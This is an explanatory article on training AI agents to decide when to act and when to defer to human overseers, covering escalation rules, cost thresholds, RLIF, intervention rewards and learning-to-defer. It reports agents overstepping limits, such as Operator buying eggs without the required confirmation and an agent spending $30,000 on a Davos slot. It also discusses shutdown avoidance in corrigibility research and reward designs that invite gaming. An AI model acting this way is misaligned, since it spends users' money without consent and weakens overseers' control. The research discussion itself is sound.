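# Training AI systems to decide when to defer to human correction

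## The decision to act or ask, and the rules a learned policy would replace

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as opening web pages, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Before each action, it can either go ahead or hand the decision to a human. That choice usually follows written rules, such as a list of actions that need approval. Researchers have proposed training the agent to make the choice instead, using reinforcement learning (a family of methods in which a program learns from numerical rewards) and the record of past human corrections. The *overseer* is the human, or a model standing in for one, who can review, correct or stop the agent. A *correction*, or intervention, is when the overseer changes, blocks or takes over what the agent was doing. To *defer*, or to ask, is to hand a decision to the overseer before acting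 on it.

Early in 2025, a Washington Post writer asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to the writer, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen from another site for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the bill to about $31. The writer had only asked it to find eggs, and learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. OpenAI's rule required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, and the company conceded that Operator had not followed it.

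That agent broke a rule that already covered the case, but a vaguer instruction can leave the rule itself unclear. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that a start-up founder told an agent to secure him a speaking slot at Davos, and it got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. An instruction to secure a slot leaves open whether the agent may pay for it.

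### The written rules and the complaints about them

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the usual rule as a formula. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to arrange such tests, in which deny rules block the most dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and everything else goes to a human.

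Commercial products use parts of this. Fortune (2026) reported that PayBox, a wallet for shopping agents, lets users cap purchases at $100 or require a notice before each one. Visa and OpenAI plan spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, is stricter for now because the user must confirm every purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* describes spending limits and product categories as plans for later.

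A confidence threshold can be chosen systematically. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) considers an organisation that scores each AI answer with a verifier, releases the answers that pass, and escalates the rest. The organisation chooses the passing score and the number of attempts the AI may make to automate as much as possible while keeping errors among the released answers below a tolerance. The paper finds that raising the passing score does not always lower the error rate among released answers.

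The most common complaint about such rules is that they ask too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve the prompts by reflex, though it was arguing for a product that replaces them, and it grants that most of the commands were probably harmless. Users' settings files also suggest that people tend to switch off a rule that asks about everything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow-rule for shell commands; 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules that came to nearly the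 same thing.

The rules also ignore context. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a shopper who has approved a $3,000 holiday budget, but not the nonrefundable fare or travel insurance that the agent picks within it. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that stays within the $5,000 limit for a family holiday but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, takes a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an airline's counteroffer that quietly drops the checked bags. Wagman, who founded Integria AI, wants richer written mandates, with conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have made the agent ask about the flights but not the hotel, and a user would have had to foresee the change to the bags in order to forbid it.

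*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks for a clean-up of generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the Trash or to delete it permanently. Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that asks whenever certain risk words appear. The rule agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten language models tested. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (about 19%), compared with 45.8% to 70.8% for the models. Pochampally built the rule as a deliberate counterexample after looking at the scenarios, so the 69.1% doesn't show how well keyword rules would do elsewhere. The pair results show that a rule can often match people's answers even if it takes no account of whether a deletion is permanent.

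Written rules still have advantages. Anyone can read them, and when Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, they followed it with 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy. Problems arise in cases the policy doesn't cover, and people disagree about those too. The three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. A learned policy would have to learn from human judgments about as divided as these.

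Learned policies are already common in research. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and counted nine that use a learned policy to decide when the AI should step in or hand over, and six that use rules or thresholds.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

The *state* is all the information the agent has at a given moment, including the instruction, the open web page, the price, and the steps so far. An *action* is anything the agent can do next. A *policy* maps states to actions. A *reward* is a number that follows an action, positive for good results and negative for bad ones. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the whole task.

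*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less in that total. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts at 0.9 of its value, a reward two steps away at 0.81, and so on. The choice of factor matters for an agent that spends money. If it buys a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong dates, the penalty comes many steps later, when the mistake is discovered. A factor far below 1 would nearly erase that penalty from the training signal.

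The simplest way to fit asking into this scheme is to add it to the list of actions. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for medical decisions. Deferring earns the reward the doctor's choice would earn, plus a small bonus that controls how strongly the program favours deferring. For a shopping or coding agent, the bonus is usually replaced by a penalty, since each question takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

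It helps to split the policy into a *task policy*, which proposes actions towards the task, and a *deference policy*, which decides whether to take each proposed action or defer. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) notes that the best choice of each depends on the other. If the deference policy hands over all the hard cases, the task policy doesn't have to handle them well, and as the task policy gets better at them, fewer need to be handed over.

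### When asking is worth its cost

Take a proposed action that has probability *p* of being wrong. An error costs *L*, and a question costs *c*. Assume for now that asking always yields the right decision. Acting alone then costs *p* × *L* on average, while asking costs *c* for certain. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) express the rule as a confidence threshold, under which a system escalates when its estimated probability of being correct is below 1 − *c* / *L*. They prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost if the estimates are calibrated, meaning, for example, that actions given a 90% chance of being correct are correct 90% of the time.

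The same ratio appears in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), where a warehouse robot has detected a collapsing shelf but is not sure how its operator weighs safety against speed. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and going ahead carries a penalty of 840 if the operator is of the type that minds. If the operator acts on the question, asking is better once the probability of that type exceeds 100/840, or about 12%.

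The written rules are rough versions of the inequality. A confidence threshold tracks *p* but treats all errors as equally harmful. A list of irreversible actions picks out cases where *L* is large. A spending limit uses price as a stand-in for *L*. It fails in the holiday example because the harm from booking the wrong weekend has little to do with whether the fare was under the limit.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 1, so the threshold for asking is a 10% chance of error. The agent faces 1,000 tasks, 800 routine and 200 unusual. It errs on 2% of the routine tasks and 20% of the unusual ones. If it never asks, it makes 16 errors on the routine tasks and 40 on the unusual ones.

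| Deference policy | Questions | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never ask | 0 | 56 | 560 |
| Ask on unusual tasks only | 200 | 16 | 360 |

Acting alone on an unusual task is a *missed deferral*, with an average loss of 2, compared with 1 for asking. Asking on a routine task is a *needless deferral*, with a loss of 1, compared with an expected 0.2 for acting alone. A needless deferral adds less loss than a missed one (0.8 versus 1), but routine tasks are four times as common as unusual ones, so always asking has the highest average loss.

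The error rate over all 1,000 tasks is 5.6%, which is below the threshold, so an agent that could not tell unusual tasks from routine ones would be right never to ask. The reduction from 560 to 360 comes entirely from telling them apart, and a rule that does this badly can be worse than no rule. Suppose a spending limit triggers a question on half of the unusual tasks and a fifth of the routine ones. It produces 260 questions, and errors on the remaining tasks add 328. The total is 588, slightly more than the 560 from never asking.

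Poor calibration is one of several things that could change these totals. If the agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points, it estimates its accuracy on unusual tasks at 95% instead of 80%, so it never asks and the total returns to 560. If it is underconfident by 10 points, it also asks about the routine tasks, and the total is 1,000. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju checked 304 combinations of language model and test condition and found overconfidence in 201 of them.

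The overseer may also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out the threshold for a junior language-model agent that can pass a task to a senior one of limited reliability. With the numbers above, if the overseer is right 95% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. At 90% reliability, the expected loss is 2, and asking on unusual tasks no longer saves anything.

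The rule also accounts only for the next step. Handing over a long task early saves the agent all the remaining work, so *Knowing When to Ask for Help* adds a term for the remaining steps, which makes early escalation more attractive. An answer to one question can also settle later ones. Reinforcement learning can in principle account for these delayed effects, unlike a fixed threshold on a single action.

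### Three meanings of learning from corrections

Most robotics work on corrections aims to use them to improve the task policy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lists several methods: DAgger has an expert provide the right action in situations the learner reaches, HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take the controls, and Sirius uses takeovers to reweight the robot's experience before the next round of training. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward. However, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that if a robot's grip slips and a person finishes the lift, crediting the whole episode with success can reinforce the bad grip.

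Corrections can also teach the agent when to ask. ThriftyDAgger, described in the same work, requests help in states that are unfamiliar or look likely to end in failure, and sets its thresholds to fit a budget of human interventions. The agent becomes better at choosing when to hand over control, though it may not become better at the task.

The third possibility is that the agent learns to accept an override. This property is usually called *corrigibility*, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines as amenability to correction, modification or shutdown by authorised humans. The humans must be authorised because an agent that follows any instruction from anyone, including malicious instructions, is submissive rather than corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats accepting overrides as an objective in its own right. Its experiment with language models that write code aims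 to have the model keep trying to pass its tests but stop trying to avoid shutdown.

Success at one of these does not establish the others, as the 1,000 tasks show. Suppose that training cuts the error rate on unusual tasks from 20% to 5%. Never asking becomes the best policy, and the total loss falls to 260, although the agent has learned nothing about when to ask. Or suppose that error rates stay the same and the agent asks on exactly the right 200 tasks, but ignores the answers. The 200 questions prevent none of the 56 errors, so the total loss is 760. Its deference policy would still look perfect to anyone who checked only where it asks. An agent that accepts every override but never asks has a total loss of 560, minus the loss from any errors the overseer catches unprompted.

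Knowing when to ask involves more than one skill. Every model Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action on paper, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

A falling number of corrections is therefore hard to interpret. The agent may be making fewer mistakes, asking before it makes them, or making them where the overseer does not look. The number also does not measure how much work humans do. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that takeovers can become rarer while people spend more hours on labelling, audits and approvals.

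## Turning a human correction into a reward

A common way to train a program on human judgments is to have people compare or rate examples of its behaviour, train a model to predict their judgments, and use the predictions as the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list corrections as one kind of feedback that can be used to train such a model. A more direct method skips the model and computes an *intervention reward* from the record of corrections, typically −1 if a correction followed an action and 0 if none did.

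Developers of self-driving vehicles and delivery robots often have such a record because they log every *disengagement*, an event in which a safety monitor switches off the automatic control. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used disengagements to teach a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. A person followed with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway. Six hours of driving covered 17.4 km and produced 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. A neural network trained on these data took the camera image and a planned series of steering commands, and predicted the probability of a disengagement at each step. While driving, the robot searched for the plan with the lowest sum of these probabilities, carried out its first command, and planned again.

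Kahn and colleagues trained a robot to avoid disengagements, the moments when a human overseer takes over, without telling it what the task was. They argue that a robot that avoids disengagements will end up doing the task anyway, and they report that theirs drove better than an imitation learner and an earlier reinforcement learning method. The argument depends on the overseer taking over for every kind of failure. Their robot could choose only its heading, but a robot that was also free to stop could avoid collisions, streets and driveways by parking. It would then have no disengagements unless the overseer took over for parking too.

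### How RLIF works

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general method that needs no planner. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) repeats four steps.

1. The robot acts under its current policy while a person watches.
2. If the person dislikes what the robot is doing, they take the controls, steer for a few steps and hand them back. They may do this several times in one attempt.
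3. The program stores every step as a *transition*, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. It labels the transition just before each takeover −1 and all the others 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains on everything stored so far, and the robot tries again with the new policy.

The last step requires an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. The stored data contain many such actions because they include the human's steering and the robot's behaviour from earlier rounds. Luo and colleagues used the existing RLPD algorithm without modifying it. They also added a few recordings of the task to the stored data before training.

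The argument for RLIF is that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can fix it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The imitation methods DAgger and HG-DAgger would teach the car to slam on the brakes at that point. RLIF instead lowers the value of the driving that made the braking necessary, so the car can learn to avoid the situation.

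### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

The −1 goes to a single action, although the real mistake may have come several steps before. The algorithm deals with this by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. It adjusts the estimates until each one matches the reward on that step plus the discounted estimate for the next:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

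Here *r* is the reward on the step, *γ* is the discount factor, *s*′ is the next state, and *a*′ is the action the current policy would take in *s*′.

Suppose a travel agent program with a discount factor of 0.9 is booking flights. It picks the wrong weekend, opens a fare, types in the passengers' names and clicks "pay". The user then takes over.

| Action | Steps before the penalised action | Value |
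|---|---|---|
| Click "pay" | 0 | −1 |
| Type the names | 1 | −0.9 |
| Open the fare | 2 | −0.81 |
| Pick the wrong weekend | 3 | about −0.73 |

After this one booking, the mistake has the least negative of the four values, and typing the names, which did no harm, looks worse. Bookings where the program picks the right weekend fix this, because it then also types the names and pays, and no correction follows. Since the state includes the dates, the algorithm can learn that paying is worth 0 with the right dates and −1 with the wrong ones. Picking the right weekend is then worth 0 and picking the wrong one −0.73, so the policy shifts towards the right one.

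The figure of −0.73 also assumes that the program would continue to the payment page. If its current policy would detect the error and return to the calendar four times out of five, the value of picking the wrong weekend is only about −0.15. The estimates therefore change as the policy improves, even for old bookings.

A higher discount factor carries the penalty further back. With 0.9, an action 20 steps before the penalised one receives about −0.12. With 0.99, the value Luo and colleagues used in their experiments, it receives about −0.82. But more harmless actions then share the penalty, and the algorithm needs more data to learn that they are harmless.

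Discounting doesn't solve another problem, that the reward penalizes all corrections equally, however serious the error. Stopping a $5,000 booking and fixing a misspelt name both produce −1. The rule for when to ask compared the harm from an error, *L*, with the burden of a question, *c*, but this reward includes neither. A policy trained on it would accept one ruinous mistake to avoid two trivial ones, provided the overseer corrected all three.

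### What the overseer's timing has to convey

RLIF can tolerate an overseer who steers badly, but it needs one who steps in at the right moments. Its central assumption is that the choice of when to intervene tracks how bad the agent's action was. Luo and colleagues simulated overseers with the following model:

The probability of a takeover is *β* if *Q*(judge)(*s*, *a*(human)) > *Q*(judge)(*s*, *a*(agent)) + *δ*, and 1 − *β* otherwise.

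The two actions are the one the overseer would take and the one the agent takes. *Q*(judge) is the overseer's opinion of how good each action is. The overseer may judge actions much better than they can perform them, just as a passenger can recognise bad driving without being able to drive well. The margin *δ* is how much worse the agent's action must be before the overseer objects, so an overseer with a small *δ* steps in over slight faults. The overseer's reliability is *β*. Luo and colleagues set it close to 1, for example at 0.95, so the overseer lets 5% of bad actions pass and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones.

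With that setting, a bad action receives an average reward of −0.95 and an acceptable one −0.05, so the two can be told apart with enough data. At *β* = 0.5 the averages are equal, and the takeovers don't show which action is bad. The model assumes that *β* and *δ* are fixed, so it doesn't cover a person whose standards shift during the day.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

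*V*(best) − *V*(learned) ≤ min[*V*(best) − *V*(judge), *V*(best) − *V*(human)] + *δε* / (1 − *γ*)

- Each *V* is the expected total discounted reward of a policy on the real task, which the learner never observes. The left side is the loss from training on interventions instead of the true reward.
- *V*(judge) belongs to the policy behind the overseer's opinions and *V*(human) to the overseer's own steering. The minimum takes whichever falls less far short of the best policy.
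- *ε* is the share of states in which the learned policy chooses a different action from the overseer's steering or from the judging policy, whichever share is larger.
- *δ* appears because each such difference can cost up to *δ* without prompting a takeover. Dividing by 1 − *γ* adds up those losses over all future steps.

Suppose the best policy is worth 80, the judging policy 75 and the overseer's steering 40, with *δ* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.99. The second term is 10, so the shortfall is at most 5 + 10 = 15 and the learned policy is worth at least 65. For DAgger, the corresponding limit uses only the overseer's steering and is 40 + 10 = 50, which guarantees a value of at least 30.

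The theorem supports a weaker claim than Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. It compares the two methods' guarantees, and a method can do much better than its guarantee. RLIF's *ε* also covers disagreement with two policies, while DAgger's covers disagreement with one, so RLIF's second term can be larger. The proof assumes that *β* is above 0.5 and that neither the judging policy nor the overseer's own steering would cause more takeovers than necessary.

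### The 2023 experiments

Luo and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-legged walker, a hopping robot and a robot hand that turns a pen. Programs at three skill levels played the overseer, and each score is an average over those levels. Pen scores are success rates in per cent, and the other two use a scale on which a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | RLIF, takeovers follow the model | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
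|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 40.9 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 42.9 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with poor overseers. On the walker, with an overseer at about 20% of the reference skill, RLIF scored about 103 and HG-DAgger about 12. With an overseer slightly better than the reference, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers matched or slightly beat RLIF (113 against 109).

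The timing of takeovers can matter a lot. On the pen task, random takeovers reduced RLIF's average from 77.8 to 35.1, below both DAgger methods and below plain imitation of the starting recordings, which reached 54.1. On the walker and the hopper, however, RLIF with random takeovers still beat the standard versions of both DAgger methods, which timing can't explain. The starting data may partly explain this result, because the hopper began with 50 expert recordings, all labelled 0, the best reward the scheme allows.

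In another test, Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer's judgment and steering separately. The walker scored about 103 when its overseer had excellent judgment but poor steering. With excellent steering but poor judgment, it scored about 79 on average, though results varied greatly between runs. It scored about 34 when both were poor. For a business training an agent on its staff's corrections, this suggests that the staff's ability to recognise a bad action matters more than their knowledge of the best alternative.

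In the tests on a real robot arm, a person took over using a 3D mouse. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded in all 20 trials after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so a takeover never came long after the mistake that prompted it.

### Other places to put the penalty

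RLIF's only reward signal comes from the corrections. When a task has its own reward, developers can add the correction penalty to it, but they must then decide how large to make the penalty and which steps to apply it to.

In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to steer through congestion. The car received 10 for completing the manoeuvre and −10 for a collision, along with smaller terms for speed or smooth steering. Each human takeover subtracted another 10, the same penalty as a collision. This penalty applied only to the first step under human control, one step later than in RLIF. The stored action on that step is the human's, so the penalty marks the situation as one to avoid, and a separate imitation term trains the car to copy what the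 human did there.

Adding a penalty to a task reward can distort the task. For instance, the car might learn to wait too long at a junction because waiting draws fewer takeovers. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty leaves the best policy unchanged if the human always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable. The proof relies on a known result about *potentials*, which are numbers a designer assigns to every state. If the designer adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, the additions cancel out over a whole route and cannot change which policy is best. Wu and colleagues give unacceptable states a negative potential, chosen so that entering one reduces the reward by exactly 10, and give all other states a potential of 0.

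The proof covers the step into an unacceptable state and the steps between acceptable ones, but not the step from an unacceptable state back to an acceptable one. On that step, the potential would have to add about 10.5 to offset the penalty at Wu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, but their reward includes no such addition. A route with a takeover in the middle therefore scores lower than it would under the task reward alone. Wu and colleagues say that the assumption about the human is hard to maintain in practice, because people's judgment varies with their condition and from one person to another. In their tests, the penalty helped, but the way the program selected human examples for training mattered most.

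*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller penalty and spreads it over several steps. It starts with a robot policy trained on 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and trains a second policy that adds small adjustments to its movements. The last action before a takeover gets a penalty of 0.05, and the two before it get 0.03 and 0.018. The penalty shrinks because it is less certain that earlier actions contributed to the problem. The robot takes seven actions a second, so the three steps cover less than half a second, and discounting carries the effect further back as usual.

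Only the first two takeovers in an attempt are penalized, so the total penalty is at most about 0.2, compared with rewards of 10 for success and −2 for failure. This cap keeps repeated takeovers from outweighing the task reward, but it also means that a third takeover adds no penalty.

After ten minutes of training with three cameras, Res-HIL threaded a cable around a post and plugged it in on 92% of trials. HIL-SERL, which trains a complete policy on human takeovers and task rewards, had a 0% success rate. Most of that gap probably comes from Res-HIL's frozen policy, which already succeeded 70% of the time by itself. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the penalty more directly by training a version without it on the easier of two peg tasks. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes, while the version without the penalty was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Removing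 the term that copies the human's corrective movements reduced success much more, to 20%. On that task, at least, the robot learned more from the content of the corrections than from their timing.

### What prompts people to take over

The simulated overseers in RLIF react to single bad actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same, using eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to take over after the robot had stalled or slipped back over several steps. The value of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not they took over.

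If people behave this way, the last action before a takeover is no worse than the ones before it, so a −1 on that action is partly misplaced. Even with the same state and action, whether a person takes over may also depend on how long the robot has been stuck. RLIF's model can't represent this, because its probability of a takeover depends only on the current state and action.

The evidence for the alternative is only suggestive. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts a takeover when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. On unseen data, it caught 61% of takeovers, while a model based on single actions caught 45%. However, only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened (11.4% for the single-action model). Participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them this, the instruction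 may have helped produce the link between low progress and takeovers.

The same data support the argument in RLIF that robots should not simply copy human steering. The researchers estimated that the participants' corrective actions implied a path to the goal about three times as long as the best one, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and give the robot a small bonus for the steps under human control, on top of a task reward for success. The bonus leads the robot to explore by trying more of what the human did rather than random movements, and the task reward determines whether it keeps that behavior. The bonus fades without a schedule because takeovers make up less of the data as the robot improves.

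With ordinary credit assignment, a bonus for being corrected would teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to takeovers. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an action three steps before the takeover would receive about 73% of the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus on human-controlled steps but takes its value for the next state from the task-only estimates, so the mistake that led to the takeover receives none of the bonus. Performance stayed stable across a fiftyfold range of bonuses with separate estimates, but fell as the bonus grew when the researchers merged them.

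Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. RLIF did not learn within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. This is evidence that RLIF learns slowly with real people, but it doesn't show that the placement of the penalty caused the failure. HIL-SERL, which has no such penalty, also failed within those limits, and one of the tasks took about 400 steps per attempt, compared with at most 50 in RLIF's own robot tests.

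On three tasks with a real robot arm and a single supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. They also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. The model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, but never succeeded when trained the same way without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of trials with Q-OIL and 30% without the bonus, over only ten trials each. Q-OIL also needed fewer human takeovers during training, 17 instead of 36 on the backpack task.

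### Fewer corrections, but no questions

These methods train the task policy, which comes to need fewer corrections, whether a takeover brings a penalty or a bonus. None of the robots can request a correction, because their only actions are steering angles, pedal positions and arm movements. A correction begins only when the overseer decides to step in, so someone has to watch the whole time.

LaND comes closest to a deference policy, because its network already estimates the chance of a disengagement. But the planner uses these estimates only to rank routes, so the robot takes the best route even if it has a 90% chance of ending in a takeover. An agent that could ask would compare that chance with *c* / *L*, which requires more accurate estimates. Kahn and colleagues trained the network on batches in which half of the sequences ended in a disengagement, which helps it learn from rare events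 but tends to make the estimates too high.

Adding "ask" to the list of actions would not be enough either, as long as the reward is −1 for a correction and 0 otherwise. If answering a question counts as a correction, the agent loses 1 every time it asks but loses 1 for acting alone only if the overseer steps in, so it has no reason to ask. If answering doesn't count, asking carries no penalty and the agent has no reason to do anything else. To get an agent that asks about some actions and not others, the designer has to give questions a separate penalty between 0 and 1.

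## Learning a separate policy for when to ask

A designer can teach an agent when to ask without changing its task policy, by training a second policy that checks each action the task policy proposes and either allows it or hands the decision to the overseer. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a case where this is the only practical choice. A hospital adopts a treatment program developed elsewhere, and regulations may prevent it from adapting the program much. Its patients may differ from the ones the program learned from, so the hospital needs to know when to rely on the program and when on its own clinicians.

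### The algorithm

The simplest version uses *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each option is in each state. The designer supplies the frozen task policy, the penalty *c* for a question, the penalty *L* for a correction and the discount factor *γ*. All estimates start at 0.

1. The task policy proposes an action, which becomes part of the state *s*.
2. The deference policy compares its estimates *Q*(*s*, act) and *Q*(*s*, defer) and picks the option with the higher one. On a small share of occasions, say 5%, it picks the other option instead. This is *exploration*, and it keeps both estimates up to date.
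3. If the choice is to act, the agent carries out the proposal. If the choice is to defer, the overseer decides what to do.
4. The reward *r* is −*c* for deferring, −*L* for acting when a correction follows, and 0 for acting when none does.
5. The program updates the estimate for the option *d* that it chose: *Q*(*s*, *d*) ← *Q*(*s*, *d*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *d*′) − *Q*(*s*, *d*)].
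6. The process repeats with the next proposal.

The maximum is the value of the better option in the next state, *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the penalty is 1 for a question and 10 for an error. Assume the overseer catches and corrects every error. Each task stands alone, so there is no next state to consider. If *α* is 1/*n* on the *n*th try, the estimate is the average reward so far. Suppose the agent acts alone on five unusual tasks and gets the third one wrong.

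| Try | Reward | Update | New estimate for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 1/1 × (0 − 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 1/2 × (0 − 0) | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 0 + 1/3 × (−10 − 0) | −3.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.33 + 1/4 × (0 + 3.33) | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 + 1/5 × (0 + 2.5) | −2 |

The estimate for deferring is −1 after the first question and stays there. Deferring looks better from the third try on, so the agent makes the fourth and fifth tries only because of exploration. The estimate for acting settles near −2 on unusual tasks, which have a 20% error rate, and near −0.2 on routine tasks. The agent therefore learns to ask only about the unusual tasks, which is the best policy in the example, without being told either error rate.

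Exploration matters most after bad luck. If the agent's first error on a routine task comes on the fifth try, its estimate for acting is −2, ten times too pessimistic, and it starts asking about routine tasks. It needs six more tries without an error to bring the estimate above −1. Without exploration, it would never make those tries. At a 5% exploration rate, they take about 120 routine tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, however, exploration makes the agent act alone on about 10 unusual tasks and ask for help on about 40 routine ones, which raises the expected total penalty from 360 to 402. Designers can reduce the rate once the estimates settle.

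### Why it can be too late to ask

Most tasks have several steps, and an error at one step can make help at the next step useless. Suppose a travel program buys nonrefundable flights and then books a hotel. There is a 20% chance that it has the wrong dates. If it does, nobody notices until the hotel step, when the loss of 10 is already certain.

| When the program asks | Expected cost |
|---|---|
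| Before buying the flights | 1 |
| Only before booking the hotel | 3 |
| Never | 2 |

Asking late is worse than never asking, because the user answers a question and loses the money anyway. A program trained to maximize only the immediate reward would still buy the flights without asking, since no correction comes right after the purchase. Q-learning avoids this through the *γ* term in step 5, which counts the later loss against the purchase.

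Joshi and colleagues built a method around this problem, Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD). At each step it compares deferring now with acting now and leaving any deferral until the next step or later. SLTD defers if

*P*[ *V*(act now) < *V*(defer now) − *c* ] > *τ*.

Each *V* is the expected total reward from that point on, including the effects of any later deferrals. The threshold *τ* is how sure the program must be that deferring is better. A deferral lasts one step, after which the program may take over again.

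Exploring on patients would be unsafe, so SLTD learns entirely from records of earlier treatment. It uses them to build many plausible models of how patients' conditions change, because the records aren't enough to determine which model is right. It computes both values under every model, working backwards from the last step. The probability in the formula is the share of models in which deferring has the higher value.

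One test was an artificial problem with eight states and 15 steps, where state 6 carried a penalty of 5 and every other state earned a reward of 1. The task policy's bad choices in states 2, 3 and 4 did no immediate harm but made state 6 more likely. The effects of the two actions swapped at step 5 and swapped back after step 12. SLTD deferred in states 2 to 4, before the harm occurred, while a version based only on the immediate reward didn't defer until state 6.

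Joshi and colleagues also used a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. They tuned each method for its best result. The table gives the total reward in each test, without subtracting the penalty for deferring, and the share of steps on which each method deferred.

| Test | Task policy alone | Expert alone | Immediate reward only | SLTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
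| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

SLTD beat the expert while deferring on about half the steps or fewer, because it could use either the expert or the learned policy, whichever was better in each state. In the first HIV case, though, its lead over the expert was within the margin of error. Looking ahead made no real difference in the diabetes test, where treatments take effect quickly.

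The diabetes expert in these tests was another trained program, and the HIV experts were standard or recommended drug therapies, so no clinician made decisions. SLTD also assumes that the overseer will keep making decisions as they did in the records.

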